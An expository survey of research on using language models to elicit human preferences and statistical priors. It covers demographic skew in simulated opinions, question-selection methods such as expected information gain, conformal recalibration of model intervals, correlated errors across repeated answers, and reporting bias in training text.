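A language model's predictions of what people want may fit some people much better than others. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers with opinion polls of 60 US demographic groups. The gap between the models and these groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, and the models represented the views of people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly. Prompting a model to answer as a member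 of a group did not close the gap.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) found that a model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named another country, the answers moved towards that country's views, but some relied on cultural stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to its speakers' views.

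Simulated people also vary too little. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play a range of Americans and rate 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the individual ratings varied less. Like the confident meal service, a learner that used these ratings as a prior would start with roughly the right average but underestimate how often people differ from it.

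Giving a language model a demographic label can distort both the average and the variation of its answers. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people. For some groups, a model given the label wrote answers closer to outsiders' impressions of the group than to its members' own answers. The models' answers also varied less than people's. Using names associated with a group instead of its label, and making the output more random, reduced these problems but did not remove them.

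These four studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so today's models may be skewed differently. Still, Arcanjo and colleagues found that a profile added little accuracy for most of their datasets. If a label can also bring in a stereotype, a designer has good reason to leave it out and ask the person instead.

### Letting the model ask the questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, used GPT-4 both to ask people about their preferences and to predict their decisions in new cases. Their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), gives the model a description of the task and the conversation so far, and prompts it for an informative question that is easy to answer. After the conversation, the model bases its predictions on the transcript.

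The study compared three kinds of question from the model: open questions, yes-or-no questions, and invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article she might want to read. It covered which articles people want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each of the 388 participants spent five minutes either answering questions or describing their preferences in another way, such as writing a paragraph for the model. They then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to their answers.

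GATE beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons of final predictions, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three subjects, though the advantage on moral questions was not statistically significant. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

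Part of the advantage may arise because people struggle to describe their own preferences. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu". A concrete example can remind someone of a case they forgot when stating a general rule.

Asking each person what they want is worthwhile only if people differ. Li and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 0 bits if everyone gives the same answer and 1 bit if people split evenly. The average was 0.77 bits, the entropy of a 77–23 split. They also had GPT-4 play people with invented biographies, to see whether simulations could replace participants. The simulated people resembled real ones on questions about articles and email addresses but not on moral questions, where people's values matter most, so designers have the least reason to trust simulations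 there.

### Expected information gain

GATE relies on the language model to judge which question would be most informative. A learner with explicit probabilities can calculate this instead. Let $r$ be what the person wants, $x$ a possible question and $y$ her answer. The expected information gain is the amount by which the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about $r$, averaged over the answers she might give:

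$$\text{EIG}(x)=H[P(r)]-\mathbb E_{y}\,H[P(r\mid y,x)]=H[P(y\mid x)]-\mathbb E_{r}\,H[P(y\mid r,x)].$$

$H$ is entropy. The right-hand side is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew what she wants. The table applies this to the meal service, using the two-group prior and assuming that half of each group likes jazz.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the service knew her group | Information gain |
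|---|---|---|---|
| Do you like jazz? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Was your last dinner vegetarian? | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Are you vegetarian? | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

Her answer to the question about jazz is the hardest for the service to predict, but it would not help the service choose her dinner. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) point out that several earlier methods left out the subtracted term and selected the question with the most uncertain answer, which here would be the one about jazz.

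An overconfident prior also affects the choice of questions. If the service's prior put the probability that a customer is vegetarian at only one in a thousand, the expected gain from "Are you vegetarian?" would fall from 0.40 bits to about 0.01. The service would rank the question near the bottom and probably never get the answer that would correct the mistake.

When Choudhury and colleagues tried to use a language model's own beliefs, they found them overconfident. The models gave too much probability to a few possibilities and often proposed ones that earlier answers had ruled out. The researchers therefore had the model generate a varied list of possibilities, removed any that conflicted with the answers so far, and gave the rest equal probability. They tested the method on Twenty Questions. The table gives the share of 100 celebrities that GPT-4o identified.

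| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| It wrote each question directly | 45% |
| It judged which candidate question was most informative | 50% |
| Expected information gain, without removing ruled-out guesses | 52% |
| Most uncertain answer | 64% |
| Expected information gain | 86% |

Across six models and three kinds of target, the full method beat direct questioning by an average of 37 percentage points. Giving every remaining possibility the same probability discards some knowledge, since it makes an obscure celebrity as likely as a famous one. The results suggest that this loss is acceptable when the model's own probabilities are so poor.

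A person's taste in films is less definite than a celebrity's name. When Choudhury and colleagues used five questions to learn the tastes of 200 simulated people, their method led to better recommendations than direct questioning, but by a smaller margin than in the celebrity task. Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer did not help. Language models simulated the people and rated the recommendations, so this result still needs a test with real viewers.

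### Keeping the beliefs outside the language model

OPEN and PEBOL also divide the work between a language model and explicit probabilities. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, and *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) presents PEBOL.

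| | GATE | OPEN | PEBOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work of the language model | Writes questions and predicts decisions | Names features and phrases questions | Writes a question about a chosen item |
| What selects the question | The language model | Expected information gain | A rule that picks a promising or uncertain item |
| Where the beliefs are | In the transcript | In weights on ten features | In one distribution for each item |
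| Tested on | 388 people | 255 people | 100 simulated users per experiment |

In OPEN, GPT-4 first names ten features of a subject and ranks them by importance. For news, one feature is whether an article discusses science. A program then gives each feature a weight with a prior centred on zero, and the prior is wider for higher-ranked features. In effect, the language model contributes the information that people differ a lot in how much they care about science news, but not whether a given reader likes or dislikes it. This prior is therefore less likely to impose a stereotype on her than one that assigns her a preference.

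The program then considers every comparison between two options with two features each and selects the one with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 turns this comparison into an ordinary question with an example article for each option. The program then uses the person's choice to update the weights through the Bradley-Terry model.

About 40 people took part in each of six versions of the experiment. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times. Handa and colleagues report that OPEN's questions led to better predictions than comparisons that GPT-4 wrote unaided. Given the same answers to OPEN's questions, the explicit weights also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. Predictions were significantly worse when participants had to interpret the lists of features themselves, without GPT-4's wording.

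Open questions worked better than comparisons when GPT-4 made the predictions, but OPEN's statistical model cannot use a free-form answer. Some participants disliked the open questions, and one complained that the chatbot missed much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Handa and colleagues think the model relied too heavily on its prior about what users want.

PEBOL aims more narrowly to find the item a person would like best. It starts with a Beta(1, 1) distribution for every item and asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether she likes patriotic films. A second language model estimates the probability $w$ that each item's description implies the preference she just expressed. PEBOL then adds $w$ to the item's $a$ and $1-w$ to its $b$. If she says yes, a film with $w=0.9$ moves to Beta(1.9, 1.1), an expected rating of 63%, while one with $w=0.1$ falls to 37%.

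For its next question, PEBOL selects one item and asks about an aspect of it. If it always selected the item with the highest expected rating, it might keep asking about patriotic films after one positive answer. Other selection rules also favour items with uncertain ratings. Thompson sampling, for example, draws a random rating for each item from its distribution and selects the item with the highest draw.

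When a user says she likes patriotic films, PEBOL's update questionably lowers the scores of films that aren't patriotic, although she may like other kinds just as much. Its prior treats all items alike, so it contains no knowledge of what is popular. The language models contribute knowledge about items and words.

Each simulated user liked one of 100 items. After ten questions, a method scored 1 if that item topped its list of recommendations, ½ if it came second, and so on, with 0 for an item outside the top ten. Random lists would average about 0.03. On restaurants, PEBOL scored 0.27, compared with 0.17 for Gemini Pro and 0.12 for GPT-3.5 working alone. PEBOL's lead over Gemini Pro was much smaller for films (0.18 to 0.15) and recipes (0.17 to 0.16). When Austin and colleagues removed the list of aspects that PEBOL had already asked about, its restaurant score fell to 0.16, so good beliefs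 about items were of limited use if the model repeated its questions.

### Whether the questions help

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a large evaluation in which 29% of attempts by leading models to learn a user's preferences led to answers that suited the user less than a generic answer would have.

Their own method, CAPE, learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. Someone who rejects a conversational tone, for example, probably wants formal definitions. Each simulated user in their tests cared about two to four features of an answer, and the system could ask about five of 15. A score of 0% means the final answer suited the user no better than a generic one, and 100% means it suited them as well as an answer written with full knowledge of their preferences.

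| Method | Score across four sets of problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to ask questions | 18–31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to ask questions | 55–76% |
| Assume the average preferences and ask nothing | 72–82% |
| CAPE, with five questions | 77–87% |

Assuming that each user had average preferences worked far better than letting a small language model generate its own questions. The comparison is a little unfair because the prompted model had no data about other users. The trained model learned from the same profiles, but it often generated the same questions for everyone, regardless of their answers.

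CAPE's five questions raised the score only four to six percentage points above what assuming the average achieved. When Bose and colleagues removed the links between preferences, further questions improved the result very slowly. By contrast, questions chosen at random did almost as well as well-chosen ones, closing 21% of the remaining gap compared with 24%. Where nobody has collected profiles, a language model could perhaps supply the links, since text contains plenty of evidence of which tastes go together. But CAPE's simulated users answered consistently, and real people may not.

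Developers can also train a language model to ask better questions. *TO-GATE* (2025) reports that penalising ineffective questions during training improved results on standard tests, but GPT-4 generated the conversations the study used. GATE and OPEN are therefore stronger evidence about real people, although both used a version of GPT-4 that is now old.

### When to ask and when to assume

Information gain measures how much an answer teaches, but it ignores what a mistake would cost. Suppose that serving meat to a vegetarian does 10 units of harm and that asking a question costs the customer 0.2 units of effort. If a fraction $p$ of customers are vegetarian and a question settles the matter, the service should ask when

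$$10p>0.2,$$

which means whenever more than 2% are vegetarian. At 8%, it should clearly ask. If serving a dish that is slightly too spicy does only 1 unit of harm and 10% of customers would mind, the expected harm is 0.1 units, and the service should choose a dish and let her change it. One answer about a lasting preference can also guide a hundred dinners, which strengthens the case for asking early.

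The calculation depends on the prior being right. If the language model put the share of vegetarians at 1%, the service would decide not to ask. When a mistake could do serious harm, as with allergies, a designer should require the question whatever the prior implies.

The prior may also be accurate for a group and still reveal little about one of its members. Suppose 60% of the customers in some district are vegetarian. A larger survey could make that figure more precise, but each customer's chance of being vegetarian would still be 60%. To tell two of these customers apart, the service needs something that differs between them, such as an answer or an order. With the ordering rates used earlier, two dinners with meat would lower the chance that a customer there is vegetarian from 60% to 0.5%.

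A service that acts on the 60% figure without asking is wrong about the other 40%. If it applies the same reasoning to other choices, people whose tastes are unusual for their group will keep getting the wrong default, while typical members rarely notice. Asking slightly inconveniences everyone. A more accurate prior would not settle whether sparing most customers the question justifies repeated mistakes about the same few people, because that is a normative question.

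The service can also act on a guess and show it to the customer, much as Wojtowicz and colleagues let people confirm or edit what the learner had inferred about their preferences. When it does ask, the question should be about the preference itself rather than a group that predicts it. "Do you eat meat?" is more informative about dinner than "What is your religion?", and the customer reveals less about herself by answering it.

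## Measuring and correcting errors in elicited knowledge

A customer can tell a meal service whether she eats meat, but not what share of customers are vegetarian or how often people who avoid nuts buy a bar without reading the label. If the service gets these numbers from a language model, someone has to check them. The model's stated uncertainty also needs checking, because it determines how much data on real behaviour the learner needs to override a wrong number.

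### How often the interval contains the truth

When a language model answers many questions with an estimate and a 95% interval, coverage is the share of those intervals that contain the true value. Well-calibrated intervals have coverage of about 95%. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about personality, health and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the answers from raw data and chose statistics that don't appear ready-made in published sources.

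Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value, ranged from 9% to 44%. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23% of the true value and coverage of 43%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median error of about 90% and coverage under 10%.

Nine of the models could reason for longer before answering. This made their intervals somewhat wider but did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage (how often the intervals contained the truth). DeepSeek-Reasoner appeared more accurate on low effort, with a median error of 6% compared with 24% on high effort. But it used up its token budget before answering most of the low-effort questions, and 89% of its responses were invalid. The few questions it did answer were probably the easier ones.

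Many of the errors were in the same direction. On a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%. A preference learner that underestimates how common a condition is will rarely ask about it. Web search did not help overall. In a small experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet's median error by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%, perhaps because a search for an unpublished statistic tends to find a published one about a different group.

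How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends on the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven mostly older models on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, but they were underconfident on easy questions. In one task, each model guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age. The correct probability came from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34% and the correct probability was about 10%.

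Across this whole task, the reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, very close to their score of 54.2%, while the chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. This looks better for reasoning than the results of Hobor and colleagues, but it compares different models rather than one model at several levels of effort, and much more has been published on life expectancy than on conscientiousness in Germany.

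Post-training also makes a model's confidence less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on exam questions. Post-training raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points. The post-trained models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. A designer who asks a model to check its own estimate should therefore at least present the estimate as someone else's.

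### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects the widths of intervals by using questions with known answers. Suppose a designer wants 80% intervals and has survey results for nine facts about shoppers. For fact $i$, let $\hat y_i$ be the model's estimate, $w_i$ the width of its interval, and $y_i$ the survey result. The score

$$s_i=\frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{w_i}$$

measures the model's error in units of its own stated uncertainty. If the model estimates that 30% of shoppers check the date on milk, with an interval from 25% to 35%, and the survey gives 44%, the error is 14 points, the width is 10 and the score is 1.4.

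Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.5. An interval centred on its estimate contains the truth only if the score is at most 0.5, so three of the nine intervals contain the truth. The designer takes the eighth score, 2.0, and extends every later interval to twice its stated width on each side of the estimate. If the model estimates a 70% chance that a nut avoider reads the label, with an interval from 65% to 75%, the corrected interval runs from 50% to 90%.

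The eighth-lowest score gives 80% coverage because the new question brings the number of scores to ten. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. In general, with $n$ known answers and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the designer takes the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. This argument holds for any distribution of the model's errors.

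If the designer fits a Beta distribution to each of the original and corrected intervals, the correction reduces the estimate's weight from the equivalent of about 137 observed shoppers to about eight.

Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the questions to find the correction and tested it on the rest. Coverage rose to nearly 95% for most combinations of model and subject. The multiplier was usually between 2 and 5. Their formula, like the one above, extends each interval by that multiple of its full width on each side, so the intervals become about four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as they describe.

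They recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject. This is slightly too few for 95% intervals, because the rule would require the 16th-smallest score and there are only 15. The minimum is 19. With 19 to 38 known answers, the rule always uses the largest score, so one odd question can set the width of every interval.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. If three quarters of the questions are easy and their intervals always contain the truth, coverage can be 95% overall but only 80% on the hard ones. The guarantee also fails if the new questions differ from those used for calibration, as when a designer calibrates on questions about breakfast cereal and then asks about allergies. Conformal prediction also doesn't change the estimates themselves, so the health figures that were too low would stay too low, with wider intervals around them.

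### Hidden names, wrong descriptions and new data

An inaccurate estimate can still help a learner that has little data. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) tested this for linear regression. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to supply a prior for each feature's weight, then compared the resulting predictions with those from standard priors centred on zero, which treat every feature as unimportant until the data show otherwise.

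Good results on public datasets might only show that a model remembers them, so Zou and Liu added several controls. When they replaced the feature names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, Claude gave every weight a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so all its information had come from the names. This control doesn't show whether the model was reasoning or remembering, because hiding the names prevents both.

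They also collected 1,434 home sales in New York City from May and June 2026, after the training cutoff of Gemini, the model they used, so it can't have memorised them. With 20 sales as training data, Gemini's prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard prior. The gain fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. Gemini may well have remembered that larger homes cost more, but that kind of memory is useful to a designer who wants facts.

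In another test, Zou and Liu gave the columns neutral names and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns. Gemini's prior followed the descriptions in all 20 rearrangements. In an earlier trial, such a prior made predictions 10% worse than a plain prior did. But when Zou and Liu kept the real names and shuffled only the descriptions, the prior barely changed on 17 of 28 problems. In preference learning, if a shop uses "natural" in an unusual sense, explaining this in the prompt may not stop the model from answering as if the word had its usual meaning.

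Three further problems used formulas from physics and economics, such as the one for pressure loss along a pipe. Gemini received a description of the setting but not the formula. It gave every relevant feature the right sign and every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but it got the sizes of the effects wrong. Zou and Liu conclude that the model contributes knowledge of signs and zeros, not magnitudes. This knowledge helps methods that only need to identify which features matter, but it is less useful to a learner that needs a magnitude, such as the rate of label-reading.

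*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates new cause-and-effect problems to rule out memorisation. The answers are hidden, and for some problems the right response is to abstain. GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the pass-or-fail tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81%. Such tests measure reasoning well, but they can't show whether a model knows how real shoppers behave, because the problems are set in invented worlds.

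### Twenty answers with the same mistake

A natural way to improve an unreliable estimate is to ask again and take the average. This works when the errors are independent. If $K$ answers each have an expected squared error $v$, and their errors average zero and have correlation $\rho$, the average of the answers has an expected squared error of

$$v\,\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}.$$

Averaging 20 answers that each have variance $v$ reduces the variance to 5% of $v$ if the answers are independent, but only to 95% of $v$ if each pair has a correlation of 0.95. In the correlated case, the other 19 answers barely reduce the variance.

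Zou and Liu found that errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 of Gemini's answers gave estimates no more accurate than a single answer. Averaging 60 answers to 20 paraphrases did no better, which suggests that the many rephrasings in *AutoElicit* do little to correct the centre of a prior.

Treating the answers as separate pieces of evidence is harmful because each answer narrows the combined prior without reducing the error the answers share. On a diabetes dataset, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true weights contained 76% of them with one answer and 10% with 20 answers. On one version of a California housing dataset, coverage fell from 42% to zero.

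If Claude and Gemini both estimate that 70% of nut avoiders read labels, their agreement shows that the answer doesn't depend on which company's model is used, but not that it is right or that the uncertainty is small. Disagreement is more informative because at least one estimate must be wrong.

Most of this evidence comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Claude gave only three answers on each of five datasets. Zou and Liu did not test whether the leading models make the same errors, but they likely do because they share training text.

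### Reporting each effect alone

A regression weight is the effect of a feature with the other features held fixed. Much of the models' shared error seems to arise because their numbers are closer to the effect of each feature considered alone.

Suppose snack bars with more protein usually have less sugar, and a shopper cares only about protein. If both features have a standard deviation of one and a correlation of $\rho$, the apparent effect of low sugar by itself is

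$$\beta_{\text{low sugar}}+\rho\,\beta_{\text{protein}}.$$

If a shopper's true weights are 0 for low sugar and 0.6 for protein, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, low sugar appears to have an effect of 0.48. A learner that uses 0.6 for protein and 0.48 for low sugar counts much of her preference for protein twice. It would recommend a low-sugar bar without protein, which doesn't interest her.

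On the diabetes data, the elicited numbers correlated at 0.89–0.97 with the effects of features taken alone, but at only 0.44–0.61 with the regression weights. On the version of the California data where Zou and Liu had set the true weights in advance, the difference between the two kinds of effect accounted for up to 97% of Gemini's squared error. When they removed this part of the error, the correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78.

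One attempted fix was to tell Gemini how the features were correlated and ask for each feature's effect with everything else held fixed, but the answers still followed the effects of features taken alone. Converting the numbers mathematically made predictions worse. The diagnosis is also incomplete, because in a test with randomly chosen true weights, the models' errors remained highly correlated even after the same correction.

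### How wrong a prior can be and still help

Zou and Liu used a fixed rule to select 18 further problems from public collections, then gave the learner 20 examples of each. Compared with the best standard prior, centring the prior on Gemini's estimates reduced the error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems, made little difference on eight, and raised the error by 8.8% to 57% on four. Two of those four used simulated data whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated, so the worst results may overstate the risk on real problems.

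A simple case shows when a wrong prior helps. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, so the learner can estimate each weight separately from $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The prior for one weight has variance $\tau^2$, and its centre is wrong by $\delta$. Bayes' rule produces a weighted average of the prior's centre and the estimate from the data, with weight $w=\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+n\tau^2)$ on the prior. The expected squared error is

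$$w^2\delta^2+(1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the bias the prior introduces, and the second is what remains of the noise. Without the prior, the error would be $\sigma^2/n$. Comparing the two shows that the prior helps when $n(\delta^2-2\tau^2)\le\sigma^2$. If $\delta^2$ is at most $2\tau^2$, it helps however much data there is. Otherwise it helps up to

$$n^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2-2\tau^2}$$

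observations and hurts after that, though the harm fades as the data take over. The table gives this limit for $\sigma^2=1$.

| Error of the prior's centre | Limit with $\tau^2=0.25$ | Limit with $\tau^2=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None, it always helps | 4 observations |
| 0.75 | 16 observations | 1 observation |
| 1 | 2 observations | 1 observation |

The last column shows the effect of overconfidence. An estimate that is wrong by 0.5 would always help if the model gave it a standard deviation of 0.5, but with a stated standard deviation of 0.1, it hurts from the fifth observation onward.

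It is also easy for an elicited prior to do better than no prior. It does better than a prior of the same width centred on zero only if its centre is closer to the true weight than zero is. If the true weight is 0.3 and the model's estimate is 0.7, a prior centred on the estimate is better than no prior, but one centred on zero would be better still. This helps explain why the gains over standard priors were small.

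### Letting the data decide how much to trust the prior

The crossover rule needs $\delta$, which nobody knows in advance. However, the learner can estimate how wrong the prior is by comparing it with the data. Zou and Liu kept the model's estimates as the centre of the prior and ignored its stated widths. They chose the width that made the observed data most probable. With uncorrelated features, this gives

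$$\hat\tau^2=\max\left(0,\;\text{average squared gap}-\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right),$$

where the gap is the difference between the model's estimate of a weight and the estimate from the data alone.

Suppose $\sigma^2=1$ and there are 20 observations, so noise alone would produce an average squared gap of 0.05. If the actual average is 0.06, the width is $\hat\tau^2=0.01$, and the prior counts as much as 100 observations. If the average is 0.55, $\hat\tau^2$ is 0.5 and the prior counts as much as two observations. The method sets one width for all the weights, so a single bad estimate among many good ones can go undetected. Giving each weight its own width did not significantly improve the results.

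In a test with random true weights, where the feature names were bound to mislead, setting the prior widths from the data cut the harm from Claude's prior to about a quarter of its original size. On an air-quality dataset, it cut the harm from Gemini's prior from 17.5% to 4.3%. But on the three datasets where the elicited priors worked well, the models' own widths gave predictions 0.5% to 2.5% better than the widths set from the data.

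The evidence-weighted mixture is more cautious still. It combines a prior centred on the model's estimates with a vague one centred on zero. If both start with equal weight, then after the learner sees data $y$ the weight on the first is

$$\frac{p(y\mid\text{elicited prior})}{p(y\mid\text{elicited prior})+p(y\mid\text{vague prior})}.$$

The mixture gives more influence to the prior that better predicted the data. In the test with random weights, it roughly halved the remaining harm. Across 40 external tests, it was never more than 7.5% worse than the best policy available. A stricter rule that either accepted or rejected the elicited prior did as much as 13.9% worse, and it accepted the harmful air-quality prior every time. The mixture seems the better default for a preference learner because it never commits fully to a prior based on a few choices.

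### From regression to preferences

Zou and Liu did not study preferences, so applying their results to preference learning is an inference. The mathematics is close, though, because the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression that predicts a choice from the differences between two options. Zou and Liu's one real problem with a yes-or-no outcome was diagnosing breast cancer, where Claude's prior helped and Gemini's hurt.

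A single choice provides less information than a measurement. When two options are about equally attractive and differ by one unit of a feature, a choice provides about as much information as a measurement with $\sigma^2=4$. By this rough conversion, the limits of 16 and two observations become 64 and eight choices, so a flawed prior may help for longer in preference learning.

Each regression also had a single set of true weights, whereas people's weights differ. As with the meal service, the prior must be wide enough to cover those differences, even if its centre is exactly right.

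Arcanjo and colleagues applied elicited priors directly to preference elicitation, but the evidence that models report each effect alone still comes from regression.

Market researchers have tested a related correction on choices between products. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) notes that demand estimates based directly on a language model's choices are unreliable, so it starts with a small group of real customers and has a language model make the same choices. It then fits $P(y\mid x,z)$, the probability of the human choice $y$ given the features of the options $x$ and the model's choice $z$. If people take the cheaper product only 60% of the time when the model takes it, the method assigns a 60% chance in new cases instead of predicting a definite choice. If the model's choices carry no information, the fitted probability can depend on $x$ alone.

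*Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) also uses a model's choices, in this case between vaccines, to supplement human data rather than replace it. The GPT models it used are now old, but it argues that the approach will remain useful as long as models and people sometimes choose differently.

### Checking one fact

These results suggest a way to check a single estimate, such as the 70% chance that a nut avoider reads the label. The designer can reword the question, which should leave the answer about the same, and then change the facts, which should change the answer. The estimate should rise for people with a dangerous allergy and fall for people who merely dislike nuts. If it stays at 70% for everyone, the model is probably answering a question about shoppers in general. An estimate that passes both checks can still be wrong, because the model may make the same mistake however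 the question is worded.

The next step is to compare the model's answers with what people do. Observation is better than a survey, since people may claim to read labels more often than they do. Recent data that the model can't have seen are better than published figures. It is more practical to check a sample of the facts than all of them, because a designer who could observe shoppers for every fact wouldn't need a language model. The sample has to be random because conformal prediction assumes that the checked facts resemble the unchecked ones. The designer can use most of the sample to correct the intervals and the rest to test whether the correction worked.

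Finally, the designer should limit the weight given to the number. In the table, the original prior has as much weight as data from 137 shoppers, and the recalibrated prior as much as data from eight. The mixture starts with equal weight on the original prior and on one that treats every rate as equally likely. The designer then observes 20 people who avoid nuts.

| Prior | Estimate before watching | If 14 of 20 read the label | If 6 of 20 read the label |
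|---|---|---|---|
| As the model stated it | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Recalibrated | 70% | 70% | 41% |
| Mixture | 60% | 70% | 32% |

All three priors reach the same estimate when the model is right, but the original prior hardly changes when the model is wrong. The mixture adapts fastest, but its estimate before any observations is pulled towards 50%. This matters because most facts in a preference learner will never be checked individually. For those facts, the recalibrated prior is probably the better choice, since it keeps the model's estimate and gives it the same weight as about eight real observations.

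## Gaps in knowledge learned from text, and what optimisation does to them

Using a language model to simulate more survey respondents reduces random error in the results, but another error remains. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) measured the distance between simulated answers and those of a real population as the number of respondents grew. The distance levelled off above zero for simulated people, whereas it approached zero for random subsamples of real people. On a question about immigration, 36% of real respondents gave the neutral answer, compared with 22% of simulated respondents.

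People without a strong view on immigration have little reason to write about it, which may explain part of that shortfall. Errors of this kind come from the text and the training, so more samples won't remove them.

### What writers leave out

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports that "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The same text contains "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". The paper uses the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between how often text mentions something and how common it is in the world. Writers try to tell readers something new and interesting, so they tend to leave out what readers already know, such as that people breathe.

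Their figures on crashes show how large the distortion can be.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions of such crashes in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The text isn't limited to American crashes in 2006, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Even so, the text has about 18,000 times as many mentions per plane crash as per car crash.

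Suppose an event happens a fraction $p$ of the time. Writers mention it with probability $a$ when it happens, and mention its absence with probability $b$ when it doesn't. Its share of the mentions is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

If 20% of people who avoid nuts read the label, and writers are ten times as likely to mention reading a label as skipping one, 71% of the mentions will describe someone reading it. More text makes the estimate of 71% more precise without moving it towards 20%. A preference learner that used 71% as the reading rate would then treat each purchase of a nut bar as much stronger evidence that the buyer doesn't avoid nuts than it is.

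### Bananas and silent viewers

Text also contains indirect evidence of what writers take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. A model that can use such clues doesn't have to rely on counting how often something is mentioned.

Larger models seem to have moved beyond counting how often phrases appear in text. "Green banana" is more common in Google's collection of books than "yellow banana", and RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, gave green as the usual colour of bananas. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models on 198 objects that have one typical colour. Counting phrases in books gave the right colour 44% of the time, and RoBERTa did no better.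 The largest version of GPT-3 reached 82% after seeing five examples, and Google's PaLM reached 81%. Only one of the ten PaLM errors the researchers examined was a clear mistake. Examples like the green banana are therefore poor evidence about current models.

Preference learning often requires an estimate of how frequently something happens, which is harder for a model than naming the usual colour of a banana. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains why. Impossible events almost never appear in text, so models correctly treat them as improbable. But writers describe unusual events too often and ordinary ones too rarely, which makes it hard for models to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

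Newer models still overestimate how often people do things worth mentioning. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, had 11 models predict the behaviour of 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, from three months of records. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, scoring 44.6 overall, while human annotators scored 56.1 on a sample of the tasks. Real users liked, shared or bought something less than 10% of the time, but models such as Gemini 3 Flash overestimated their engagement by 40–60%.

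Reporting bias could produce this error, since people tell others about a video they shared but not about the fifty they scrolled past. Post-training may also contribute. Chen and colleagues don't attribute this error to reporting bias, though they do use it to explain why simulated customers were much more polite to customer service than real ones.

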